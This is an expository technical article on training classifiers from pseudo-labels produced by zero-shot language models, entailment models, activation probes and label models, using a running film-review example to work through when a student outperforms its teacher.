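# Training a classifier on pseudo-labels from a zero-shot model, and when the student outperforms its teacher

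## What pseudo-labeling is, and why a better student needs explaining

Pseudo-labeling is a way to train a classifier without paying people to label its training data. A teacher guesses labels for a large unlabeled collection, and a model called the student trains on those labels as if they were correct. The teacher might be a zero-shot model, which is a language model prompted with a description of the task but no labeled examples, or something as crude as a list of keywords. The student is usually a language model that has been pretrained on general text and is then fine-tuned, or trained further, for the task.

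The teacher makes mistakes, so some of the pseudo-labels it produces are wrong. The student often learns these mistakes, but researchers keep finding students that are more accurate than the labels they learned from. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this effect surprising and credit it with much of the method's practical success. It is surprising because nothing in the training shows the student which labels are wrong.

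### Sorting film reviews

Suppose the owner of a website with 50,000 film reviews and no star ratings wants to sort the reviews into positive and negative. The owner should first set aside perhaps 1,000 reviews and have careful annotators label them by hand. These clean labels, which can be assumed correct, are used only to test the finished classifier, not to train it.

The teacher then labels the other 49,000. The owner could show a language model each review and ask whether the writer liked the film. Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision*, mention an off-the-shelf tool for this job, the sentiment program TextBlob, and warn that labels from such tools are noisy. Lang and colleagues use a teacher with two rules: a review containing "incredible" is positive, and a review containing "horrible" is negative. The teacher abstains on anything else. The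 share of examples that get a label is the teacher's coverage. If 30% of the reviews contain either word, coverage is 30%, and the student gets no labels for the rest. A language model can abstain too, if the owner throws away its low-confidence answers.

A hard pseudo-label names a single class, while a soft one gives each class a probability, say 0.8 positive and 0.2 negative. Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision*, define a pseudo-label as a vector of class probabilities that came from a predictive model and was not given as part of the problem. This definition covers both kinds, since a hard label is the special case with all the probability on one class. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, tried both on photographs and found that both worked well, with soft labels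 slightly ahead on images unlike those in the original training set.

Two optional steps come next. An owner with several teachers, perhaps three differently worded prompts and the keyword rules, has to merge their answers into one label per review, by majority vote or with a statistical model of how reliable each teacher is. The owner can also filter the examples, which makes the labels cleaner but reduces coverage. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025) describes the usual method as keeping the examples whose merged label has a high enough probability and treating that label as the actual one. Xie and colleagues kept images on which a classifier's confidence was above 0.3. They also balanced the classes by taking at most 130,000 images for each and duplicating images where a class fell short.

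Now the student trains. Write xᵢ for a review, ỹᵢ for its pseudo-label, f(xᵢ) for the student's prediction and ℓ for a loss that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. Fine-tuning adjusts the student to make the average

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), ỹᵢ)

as small as possible over the n labeled reviews. The true labels appear nowhere in it.

Finally, the owner scores both the teacher and the student on the 1,000 reviews with clean labels. Measuring the student's agreement with the teacher on fresh reviews can't replace this test, because a perfect copy of the teacher would score 100%.

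### The perfect-fit puzzle

If the student learns to give every review exactly the label the teacher gave it, it makes the same mistakes as the teacher and has the same accuracy. Soft labels don't change this. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for them, is lowest when the student outputs the teacher's own probability, so a perfect student reproduces the 0.8 and therefore the label "positive". The student can be more accurate than the teacher's labels only if it fails to fit some of them.

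A student that memorizes every training label could still differ from the teacher on reviews it has never seen, but it has less room to differ as the unlabeled collection grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that with unlimited data, naive training on the teacher's labels should end in perfect imitation. More unlabeled text, which normally helps, could therefore in principle bring a better student down to the teacher's level.

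Failing to fit is not enough by itself, either. With two classes, whenever student and teacher disagree exactly one of them is right, so each disagreement is either a correction or a new error. Say the teacher is right on 600 of the 1,000 test reviews and the student on 700. The student might have corrected 100 labels and spoiled none, or corrected 180 and spoiled 80. More generally, let e be the teacher's error rate, c the fraction of wrong labels the student corrects, and b the fraction of right labels it spoils. The student comes out ahead only if

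e · c > (1 − e) · b.

If a teacher is 90% accurate, its right labels outnumber its wrong ones nine to one. A student that gets 2% of the right labels wrong must correct 18% of the wrong ones to break even, and a student that disagrees at random with a tenth of all labels loses nine points of accuracy for every one it gains. To explain how a student outperforms its teacher, we therefore need to explain why it fails to fit wrong labels at a much higher rate than right ones.

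The two keyword rules show that part of the answer must lie in the student. Lang and colleagues first consider a bag-of-words student, a classifier that looks only at which words a review contains. It can reach zero training error by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on every other word. But it then only repeats the rules on reviews where they apply and has no basis for classifying any others. They then replace it with a simple linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. This student does better than the rules on reviews containing one of the two words, and reasonably well on reviews containing neither.

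The labels and the objective were the same both times. Lang and colleagues call the two gains pseudolabel correction, where the student is more accurate than its pseudo-labels on examples the teacher labeled, and coverage expansion, where the student is accurate on examples where the teacher abstained. The two are easy to confuse when reading results. For example, suppose a set of rules covers 30% of reviews and is right on 85% of those, and a student scores 85% on the same reviews and 80% on the rest. The student scores 81.5% overall, which looks like a drop from 85%, but the rules would score only 60.5% overall if a coin flip replaced each abstention. The student's gain is all coverage expansion, because it is no more accurate than the rules on the reviews they labeled.

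Training details also matter. Xie and colleagues deliberately made it harder for the student to fit the teacher's labels perfectly. The teacher labeled undistorted images, and the student had to produce the same labels from distorted versions, with parts of its network randomly switched off. Accuracy rose by around 0.8 percentage points at every model size they tried, even when teacher and student had the same architecture and there was only one round of training. The students also trained on ImageNet's human labels, so the gain doesn't show how well pseudo-labels would work alone.

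### Neighboring methods and a tangle of names

Several other methods have a teacher and a student, or something close to it, but not all of them raise the puzzle of a student that outperforms its teacher. Classical knowledge distillation trains a smaller, faster model to imitate a large, accurate one. The aim is to lose as little accuracy as possible, so perfect imitation would be a complete success. A website owner who uses a very capable language model to label reviews for a small, cheap classifier is doing something close to distillation, and the result needs explaining only if the classifier turns out to be more accurate than the language model.

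In self-training, a model learns from a small set of clean labels, labels some of the unlabeled examples, adds them to its training set and retrains. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) note in *Self-Training* that if the model labeled all the unlabeled data in the first round, its successor would perform identically to it. For that reason, self-training algorithms usually add only a portion of the data each round, typically the examples on which the model is most confident.

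Self-training is a form of semi-supervised learning, which means learning from a few clean labels and many unlabeled examples. Its training objective typically has one term for the clean labels and another for the unlabeled examples, and the clean term gives the student some evidence against a bad pseudo-label. The owner of the film website keeps all the clean labels for testing, so the training objective there has no clean term. Zhang and colleagues argue that semi-supervised learning only partly solves the shortage of labeled data because it still needs clean labels.

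Burns and colleagues use the term "weak-to-strong generalization" for cases where a more capable student trains on a less capable teacher's labels and outperforms it. They wanted to know how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model supervising a large one as a stand-in. Most of their teachers were small models fine-tuned on correct labels rather than zero-shot models. A zero-shot teacher can be weaker than its student, about equal or much stronger, and the term applies only when the teacher is weaker.

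The term "weak supervision" has been used for nearly all of this. Zhang and colleagues use it for labels from rules, databases, existing models and crowd workers. Kage and colleagues use it for methods that treat their initial labels as unreliable and revise them during training. Burns and colleagues call their own setup a special type of weak supervision. The term is also used as a synonym for semi-supervised learning. A paper's title is therefore a poor guide to whether its student was trained on any clean labels.

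The idea is older than any of these names. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analyzed a machine that learns to detect an unknown pattern from its own output instead of a teacher's, and calculated that it never quite becomes the optimal detector but in practice performs almost as well. In a separate line of work, Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009), in *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, took pairs of names that the database Freebase listed as related, such as a city and the country containing it, and treated sentences mentioning both as examples of that relation. Such sentences often don't express the relation. For example, a sentence about Henry's Edict of Nantes helping the Protestants of France is little evidence that Nantes is in France. Their classifier still extracted 10,000 new facts at a precision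 of 67.6%. *Data Programming* (2016) generalized the approach to many noisy sources at once. The term "pseudo-label" comes from Lee's *Pseudo-Label* (2013), in which a neural network treated its own most probable class for each unlabeled image as the true label. With 600 labeled images of handwritten digits, this cut the network's test error from 8.57% to 5.03%.

### What counts as outperforming the teacher

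A claim that the student "beat its teacher" can mean several things. The student may have beaten the labels it trained on. It may have beaten the best single teacher, which is a different test when the labels combine several teachers' answers. Or it may have matched the clean-label student, the same model trained on clean labels, which is the usual ceiling for comparison.

Suppose three prompts label the film reviews with accuracies of 82%, 74% and 70%, and their majority vote is right 78% of the time. A student trained on the vote scores 80%, and the clean-label student scores 92%. The student trained on the vote is more accurate than its labels but less accurate than the best prompt, which the owner could have used alone without any training. It is also twelve points below the clean-label ceiling.

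Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that none of these achievements implies another, for students that fit a linear model on fixed features and for error measured as a squared difference. The student inherits the part of the merged labels' error that its features can express and filters out the rest. Its error is then the clean-label student's error plus the inherited part, so it beats its labels only if the error it filters out is larger than the clean-label student's own error. For example, if the clean-label student has an error of 2 and the labels have an error of 1, all of it filterable, the student ends up with an error of 2, which matches the clean-label student's error but is twice the labels' error.

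The common yardstick for the distance to the ceiling is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which Burns and colleagues introduced:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (clean-label student − teacher)

All three scores must come from the same test. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and a clean-label student 80%, PGR is 10/20, or 0.5, which means the student has closed half the gap. PGR is 0 when the student only matches the teacher, and 1 when it matches the clean-label student. It is negative when the student scores below the teacher, provided the teacher scores below the clean-label student.

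Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show the size of the gap. Accuracies of 94%, 95% and 96% also give 0.5, and with a gap that small, a few test reviews can change the result substantially. PGR also depends on which teacher is used. In the example with three prompts, it is 0.14 measured from the majority vote and −0.2 measured from the best prompt. And it stops making sense when the teacher is better than the clean-label student, which can happen with a strong zero-shot model and a small student. If the teacher is at 90% and the student and clean-label student are both at 85%, PGR is a perfect 1 even though the student is less accurate than its teacher.

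PGR is also mostly a tool for researchers, because computing it requires training the clean-label student, which takes clean labels for a whole training set. The website owner has 1,000 clean labels, reserved for testing. With those, the owner can compare the student with the majority vote and with each prompt, but can't find out how well the clean-label student would perform.

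## How a zero-shot or unsupervised model produces labels

The owner of the film website needs a teacher that can label 49,000 reviews without any labeled examples. A language model can do this by comparing how likely it is to write "Positive" or "Negative" next. An entailment model, which predicts whether one sentence follows from another, can score the statement "this review is positive" against the review. A small classifier called a probe can predict the label from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text.

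### Comparing the probabilities of answer words

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. To label reviews by sentiment, someone can put each one into a template such as "Input: (review) Sentiment:" and look up the probabilities of the two answer words. If "Positive" has probability 0.30 and "Negative" has 0.20, with the rest spread over other tokens, rescaling the two to add up to 1 gives a soft pseudo-label of 0.6 positive and 0.4 negative. Taking the more probable class gives a hard label of positive. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) scored answers this way in *Calibrate Before Use* to study GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. When a class name takes several tokens, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, average its tokens' log probabilities.

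A simpler method is to prompt the model for a label and read its output. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) prompted the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B to write 1 if a tweet contained concrete information about a cyber threat and 0 otherwise. This method works with any chat model, but it produces only a hard label, with no probability to correct or filter by.

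The choice of answer words can distort the labels. Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-3 on DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries divided equally among 14 topics, and it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". GPT-3 tended to predict a topic more often if the topic's name was more common on the web (a correlation of 0.67). The rest of the prompt's wording also affects accuracy. Burns, Ye and colleagues tried about nine prompts on each of 10 datasets, and the standard deviation of zero-shot accuracy across prompts averaged 6.9 percentage points.

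A prompt's class definitions can also differ from those used by the people who labeled the test data. Kurniawan and colleagues ran the same prompt on three collections of tweets and scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tweets that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant tweets that get flagged). On their own collection, where the annotators used much the same definition as the prompt, Llama-3.3-70B had an F1 of 0.92. On the second, its F1 was 0.72 because it found only 63% of the relevant tweets. Kurniawan and colleagues suspect that many of the tweets it missed fell outside the prompt's definition. On the third, it found 97% of the relevant tweets, but 28% of the tweets it flagged were irrelevant.

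### Correcting answer-word bias

Zhao and colleagues propose a correction called contextual calibration. It measures the bias by giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A" in place of the review. With an unbiased prompt, the model would score this input as 50% positive. With one of their prompts, which included two labeled examples, the model scored it as 61.8% positive.

Let p_k be the probability of answer k on the actual review and c_k its probability on the empty input. The corrected probability is

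q_k = (p_k / c_k) / Σ_j (p_j / c_j)

Suppose a lukewarm review scores 0.55 positive and 0.45 negative under that prompt, so its uncorrected label is positive. Dividing gives 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18, which rescale to 0.43 and 0.57, so the corrected label is negative. With two classes, the correction is equivalent to moving the cutoff for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.618, which reverses the label of every review whose positive score falls between those values.

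With no labeled examples in the prompt, calibration raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 43.9% to 73.9% on news topics and from 22.0% to 59.7% on DBPedia. Accuracy rose less on film reviews, from 71.6% to 75.8%, and did not improve on one entailment test.

The empty input isn't always neutral, though. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of judging whether a sentence answers a question. If both the question and the sentence are "N/A", they match word for word, so the model gives "yes" a higher probability, and dividing by that probability can add a bias instead of removing one. Burns, Ye and colleagues instead moved the cutoff until half the predictions fell in each class, and gained about five points on average. That suited their test sets, which they had balanced. If 80% of the website's reviews are positive, a forced 50/50 split mislabels at least 30% of them.

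The owner can't fix a bad cutoff by adding more unlabeled reviews, since it pushes all of their labels in the same direction.

### Scoring a statement against the text

Textual entailment is the task of deciding whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Yin, Hay and Roth (2019) turned it into a general way to classify text in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*. They trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on existing datasets of premise-hypothesis pairs. To classify a new text by topic, they used it as the premise and put each class name into a template to form a hypothesis, such as "this text is about sports". They also tried using a dictionary definition of the class.

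An ordinary classifier represents its classes only as numbers, so it can't predict a class that was missing from its training data. An entailment model takes the class name as part of its input text, so the owner can add a class by typing a word.

*Zero-Shot Text Classification with Self-Training* (Gera, Halfon and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the scoring with a sentence by someone thrilled to have a paper accepted at a conference. The hypothesis "This example is joy" scores 0.9, while the hypotheses for guilt and anger score 0.3 and 0.1, so the label is joy. The scores don't have to add up to 1, because the model judges each hypothesis separately.

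That also makes the method slow when there are many classes. The entailment teacher in *Student-Guided Teacher Distillation for Efficient LLM Task Routing* (2026) processes 60 pairs to score one text against 60 classes, while its student produces all 60 scores in a single pass.

### Probing a model's activations

Burns, Ye and colleagues looked for labels in a language model's activations instead of its output. A model that has learned to imitate human text may write something false even when its activations carry information about what is true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a clear-cut statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

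For the film reviews, it would work like this. Write two versions of each review, one ending in the answer "Positive" and one ending in "Negative", run both through the language model and record the activations at the last token. The most obvious difference between the two sets is the final word, so subtract from every "Positive" version the average of all the "Positive" versions, and do the same for "Negative". The probe then takes a weighted sum of the remaining numbers and squashes it into a probability that the version is true. Call the two probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only the probe, to make the average of

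(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

as small as possible over all the reviews.

The left-hand term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything would meet that condition, but the right-hand term, which measures confidence, adds a loss of 0.25 per review. A probe that answers 0 to everything has no confidence loss but a consistency loss of 1. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 keep both terms low, for a total loss of 0.01. A review's label depends on whether the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

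But probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 also give a loss of 0.01. A probe that calls every true version false is just as consistent and confident, so training can produce either that probe or its opposite. CCS therefore sorts the reviews into two groups without showing which group is positive, and the wrong choice turns an accuracy of 71% into 29%. Burns, Ye and colleagues tried both choices in their tests and reported the better result, which requires knowing the right answers. They also outline a way to make the choice without labels, using statements joined by "and". The website owner could use 25 clean labels instead. If the probe is right 71% of the time, a majority of the 25 would point to the wrong choice only about 1% of the time.

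Averaged over five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot prompting and 83.7% for a classifier trained on the same activations with true labels. It also depended less on the wording of the prompt. Starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions lowered the zero-shot accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. With RoBERTa, however, CCS was two points worse than prompting.

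The CCS loss has no term for truth, so any property that flips between the two versions of a statement can satisfy it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, the wording of the answer, and that CCS then relies on the next most prominent difference being the model's knowledge. If that difference is something else, the probe can be confident and consistent while tracking it instead of truth.

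### Keeping only the confident labels

A teacher that outputs probabilities can abstain when its confidence is low. Suppose the film-review teacher is right on 96% of the 20,000 reviews where its confidence is at least 0.95, on 85% of the 15,000 where it is between 0.8 and 0.95, and on 62% of the remaining 14,000. Keeping every label gives 83% accuracy. A threshold of 0.8 keeps 71% of the reviews at 91% accuracy, and a threshold of 0.95 keeps 41% at 96% accuracy.

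The effect of a confidence threshold depends on how confidence is computed. *LIME* (2022) trains a BERT student on labels from an entailment model and discards those with confidence under 50%. It computes confidence by raising e to the power of each class's entailment score and dividing by the sum over all classes. For the scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 in the joy example, this gives just over 50%, so the label is barely kept even though its score is three times the next highest. With four classes and scores between 0 and 1, no label could reach 50%.

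Thresholds also help only if confident labels are more often right. A prompt that favors "Positive" can produce confident but wrong labels for negative reviews, so it makes sense to calibrate before filtering. Even correct confident labels may come from easy examples, from which the student learns little. Gera and colleagues ran into this problem in the experiment below.

### Entailment models trained on their own labels

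Gera and colleagues tested whether an entailment model could improve at a task by training on its own guesses. They gave three off-the-shelf models the class names and at most 10,000 unlabeled texts from each of eight datasets. For each class, they kept the 1% of texts (100 out of 10,000) where the model's score for that class was furthest ahead of the runner-up's. On a two-class dataset, they therefore kept only 2% of the texts.

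Each kept text became two training pairs, one with its predicted class, labeled "entails", and one with a randomly chosen different class, labeled "contradicts". To make the texts harder to classify, they hid the word closest in meaning to the predicted class, such as "thrilled" for joy. They fine-tuned each model on these pairs, used the new model to relabel the texts, and repeated the training once. The table shows test accuracy in percent before and after, averaged over five runs.

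| Dataset | BART | DeBERTa | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (topics) | 45.0 → 63.7 | 50.8 → 67.8 | 34.1 → 65.8 |
| AG News (topics) | 66.2 → 74.2 | 73.2 → 81.4 | 62.4 → 76.5 |
| DBPedia (topics) | 74.7 → 94.1 | 74.7 → 94.5 | 69.8 → 92.2 |
| Yahoo! Answers (topics) | 48.3 → 61.0 | 43.5 → 62.0 | 35.9 → 59.8 |
| GoEmotions (emotions) | 19.7 → 28.1 | 25.0 → 30.3 | 21.4 → 29.3 |
| ISEAR (emotions) | 56.0 → 65.3 | 58.5 → 59.5 | 52.0 → 56.7 |
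| Amazon (sentiment) | 93.3 → 94.7 | 92.2 → 95.0 | 93.1 → 94.3 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 91.7 → 92.2 | 90.3 → 92.3 | 90.7 → 92.5 |
| Average | 61.9 → 71.7 | 63.5 → 72.8 | 57.4 → 70.9 |

The student beat the zero-shot model in all 24 cases. It started as a copy of its teacher, so the gain can't come from starting with a more capable model. Gera and colleagues suggest that the teacher had never been trained to tell the class names apart, for example "guilt" from "shame", and that its training had rarely included sentences like "This example is joy". Training on even rough labels teaches the student to distinguish the class names and exposes it to such sentences.

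Part of the gain may come from selecting the same number of texts for each class, which biases the student toward predicting the classes equally often. The zero-shot scores were uncalibrated, and all but one of the datasets were balanced, so calibrating the scores might have achieved some of the same improvement without any training.

Hiding the telltale word was important on ISEAR, a dataset of emotional experiences. When the word was visible, self-training made all three models worse, with BART falling from 56.0% to 48.0%. Self-training on one task could also make a model worse at another. BART lost 19 points on ISEAR after self-training on Amazon reviews, although training on one set of topics usually helped with the others.

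*Entailment as Robust Self-Learner* (Ge, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports smaller gains. On four two-class language tasks, with 2,000 unlabeled examples each, ordinary self-training raised DeBERTa's average accuracy from 82.9% to 83.7% and RoBERTa's from 79.8% to 81.0%. The paper's own method labels each example several times, drops the least certain labels, and takes a vote among the rest. It reached 86.1% with DeBERTa and 84.6% with RoBERTa.

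Results were uneven on tasks with more classes. On AG News, ordinary self-training lowered DeBERTa's accuracy from 73.4% to 73.1%, and the improved method raised it to 73.6%. Gera and colleagues had gained eight points on the same dataset with a DeBERTa model that started from almost the same accuracy. One likely reason for the difference is that Ge and colleagues used only 50 unlabeled examples for each of these tasks.

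### Current language models as labelers

Those entailment models were weak teachers on many tasks, which left their students a lot of room to improve on them. Current language models are better labelers, and the student is usually a much smaller model. In studies from 2026, the student mostly matches or trails its teacher, and the main reason to train one is that it is cheaper and faster to run.

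*LLMAAA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to label text for three datasets where the task was to find names or relations between people, and trained BERT students on 500 of its labels. With randomly chosen texts, the students had an average F1 of 75.26, against 75.28 for ChatGPT. They reached 79.21 only when ChatGPT labeled the texts the student was least sure about. The setup was not purely zero-shot, because 100 human-labeled examples helped to prompt ChatGPT and to weight the student's training data.

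Suslov and Hashimoto (2026) give the best recent evidence that a student can outperform its teacher, in *Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model*. They had Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, rate 10,889 sentences from novels on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), then trained five BERT models of different sizes on the ratings. They tested the models on 1,923 sentences from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* that two people had rated. On the 305 sentences that people found clearly positive or negative, the BERT-base student was off by 0.73 points on average, compared with 1.12 for its teacher.

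But the teacher was still slightly better at ranking sentences from negative to positive, with a rank correlation of 0.604 against 0.589 for the best student. Over all 1,923 sentences, the students had smaller errors than the teacher, but always guessing 5 gave smaller errors than any of them, because 84% of the human ratings lay between 4 and 6. The students' errors may have been smaller than the teacher's simply because their ratings were less extreme, since each student averaged over possible scores while the teacher gave a single score.

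When classes are imbalanced, a student can score higher than its teacher simply by predicting the most common class most of the time. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a small student classified the urgency of texts with 72.4% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for its teacher. The student gave the most common label to the large majority of texts, and giving that label to every text would have scored about 74%.

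In the cybersecurity study, Kurniawan and colleagues trained four students on 11,451 tweets labeled by Llama-3.3-70B. The students' F1 scores ranged from 0.924 to 0.933, and the teacher's was 0.923. Gaps this small could easily be chance, and the scores come from two different samples of 400 tweets. The same students scored higher, from 0.935 to 0.954, when trained on only 1,497 tweets labeled by people. Training on the machine labels still gave about 98% of the F1 reached with human labels. At the price the study gives for 400 tweets, labeling all 11,451 by machine would have cost about 45 cents.

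Other students clearly perform worse than their teachers. *SHIELD* (2026) trained a model with 184 million parameters to find names, dates and other identifying details in medical notes, using about 13,000 samples labeled by a large language model. The student had lower recall than its teacher in every category. *Auto-Features* (2026) trained a student to recognize equipment in car adverts, using labels from Google's Gemini. Against human labels, the student scored an F1 of 55.2 and Gemini scored 70.2, though Gemini's task was easier because the mentions of each feature were already marked and it only had to link them. The same student scored 68.4 on adverts that Gemini had labeled, so a test with the teacher's labels would have overstated its F1 by about 13 points.

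In some newer methods, the student outperforms its teacher because it is trained to do more than copy the teacher's labels. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) has the language model list several possible labels when it is unsure, then trains the student to identify the correct one. It reports better results than labeling with the language model directly. Wang, Song and Xia (2026), in *Bridging Weakly-Supervised Learning and VLM Distillation*, take a similar approach with images. Two students check each other's training labels, and the result is more accurate than the zero-shot model that supplied the labels. Adding some true labels is another option, although Chung and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Noisy Zero-shot Pseudolabels*, say earlier attempts to combine true and zero-shot labels had mixed results.

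Plain imitation can remove a teacher's random errors. *CHSM8* (2026) needed descriptions of playing style for 22.3 million sides of chess games, more than it was practical to label with its teacher, Gemma 4 31B. A student with about a billion parameters labeled them in four and a half hours on 12 processors. The student's labels agreed with the teacher's better than a second set of the teacher's own labels did, because the teacher's answers varied randomly between runs and the student had learned the most likely one. The student also reproduced the teacher's consistent errors, and 4.5% of its labels contradicted the facts of the game, compared with 4.7% of the teacher's.

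## Combining several noisy labelers with a label model

The owner of the film website could write several prompts and a few keyword rules, and their labels will conflict on some reviews. A majority vote counts every labeler equally, but if one prompt is right 90% of the time and another 70%, the better prompt should probably get more weight. Measuring those accuracies would require clean labels, which the owner is saving for the final test. A label model estimates the accuracies from the votes alone, then uses them to combine the votes into one label per review.

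### Labeling functions and the matrix of votes

In the *Data Programming* framework, people write labeling functions, short programs that either vote for an example's class or abstain. The vote can come from a keyword rule, a database lookup, an existing classifier, a human annotator or a prompt. A labeling function doesn't have to be very accurate or cover many examples. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes the software system that put this framework into use. One labeling function in the paper looks for the word "causes" between the names of a chemical and a disease. It votes "true" if the chemical comes first, "false" if the disease comes first, and abstains if the word isn't there.

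Running every function on every example produces a matrix of votes. With +1 for positive, −1 for negative and 0 for an abstention, part of the matrix for the film reviews might look like this:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Review 2 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Review 3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Review 4 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

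A standard label model uses only this matrix and never the text of the reviews.

Before data programming, developers often put their rules in a fixed order and used the first one that gave an answer. *Data Programming* reports on three systems that its team and collaborators had built this way to extract relations from news articles and biomedical papers. Tuning the order often took weeks or more. Combining the same rules with a label model instead raised the F1 of the trained classifiers by 2.34 points on average.

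### A model with the true label hidden

The label model in *Data Programming* is a generative model: it describes how the votes could have been produced. In its simplest version, each review has an unobserved true class y, which is positive or negative with equal probability. Labeling function j votes with probability βⱼ, and when it votes, it is right with probability αⱼ. The functions make errors independently, so if one gets a review wrong, the others are no more likely to get it wrong.

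The probability of a row of votes together with a true class y is then ½ times one factor for each function:

- βⱼαⱼ if the function votes for y
- βⱼ(1 − αⱼ) if it votes for the other class
- 1 − βⱼ if it abstains

Since y is hidden, the probability of the votes alone is this product summed over y = +1 and y = −1. Fitting the model means finding the α and β that maximize the probability of the whole observed matrix. Roughly, a function gets a high α if it tends to agree with other functions that have a high α.

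This idea is much older than data programming. Dawid and Skene published it in 1979, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, for human observers who disagree. Their algorithm can start by treating the majority vote as the truth and computing each observer's error rates against it. It then uses those error rates to make a better guess at the truth, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. When the labelers are independent, data programming is equivalent to the basic model that researchers use for crowd workers. The main difference is that a crowdsourcing project has many workers who each label a few items, while data programming has a few functions that each label a large part of the collection.

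Given each labeler's accuracy αⱼ, Bayes' rule turns each row of votes into a probability that the review is positive. The odds start at 1. Each positive vote multiplies them by αⱼ/(1 − αⱼ), and each negative vote divides them by the same ratio. Abstentions don't change the odds in this version of the model.

The student trains on these probabilities. If pᵢ is the probability that review i is positive, its contribution to the loss is

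pᵢ · ℓ(f(xᵢ), +1) + (1 − pᵢ) · ℓ(f(xᵢ), −1)

This is the student's expected loss if the true label is positive with probability pᵢ. With cross-entropy, minimizing it is the same as training on a soft pseudo-label. A review with a probability of 0.98 trains the student to predict "positive" with high confidence, while one with a probability of 0.51 trains it to give the two classes nearly equal probability.

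### Working out accuracy from agreement

If three labelers make independent errors, a few lines of algebra are enough to estimate each one's accuracy without any correct answers. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this algebra in a label model called FlyingSquid.

Suppose the classes are balanced, three labelers vote +1 or −1 on every review, and each is equally accurate on both classes. Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be their votes. The product v₁y is +1 when labeler 1 is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is

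a₁ = E[v₁y] = 2 × accuracy − 1

A perfect labeler has a = 1 and a coin flip has a = 0. Now multiply two labelers' votes together. Because y² is always 1, v₁v₂ equals (v₁y)(v₂y), and because the errors are independent, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

E[v₁v₂] = a₁a₂

The left-hand side, E₁₂, is the share of reviews on which the two labelers agree minus the share on which they disagree. The owner can compute it without knowing any true labels.

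Two labelers aren't enough, because they give one equation with two unknowns. If E₁₂ is 0.48, their accuracies could be 90% and 80%, or 98% and 75%. A third labeler brings the total to three equations and three unknowns, and the solution for labeler 1 is

a₁ = √(E₁₂ · E₁₃ / E₂₃)

For example, suppose prompts A, B and C are right on 90%, 80% and 70% of reviews, so their values of a are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The owner sees only how often the prompts agree. A and B agree on 74% of reviews, so E₁₂ = 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. A and C agree on 66%, so E₁₃ = 0.32, and B and C agree on 62%, so E₂₃ = 0.24. The formula gives a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so the estimated accuracy of prompt A is 90%, which is correct. The matching formulas for B and C give 0.6 and 0.4.

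The formula does not determine the sign. Three labelers with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with each other exactly as often as these three do. The CCS probe had the same problem, since its loss was the same when true and false were swapped. Fu and colleagues choose the sign by assuming that the labelers do better than chance on average. With more than three labelers, they compute each accuracy from every group of three and take the mean or median. On their benchmark tasks with simple structure, their method was on average 170 times faster than earlier label models.

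### What the owner gains from knowing the accuracies

The best way to combine independent votes is to weight each by the logarithm of α/(1 − α). For A, B and C, the weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. B and C together weigh 2.23, just enough to outvote A, so any two prompts outvote the third and the best weighted vote is the majority vote. It is right on 90.2% of reviews, barely more than prompt A alone.

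So in this example the label model doesn't change a single hard label. It only changes the probabilities:

| Votes | Share of reviews | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 51% | 98.8% |
| A and B against C | 23% | 93.9% |
| A and C against B | 15% | 84.0% |
| B and C against A | 11% | 50.9% |

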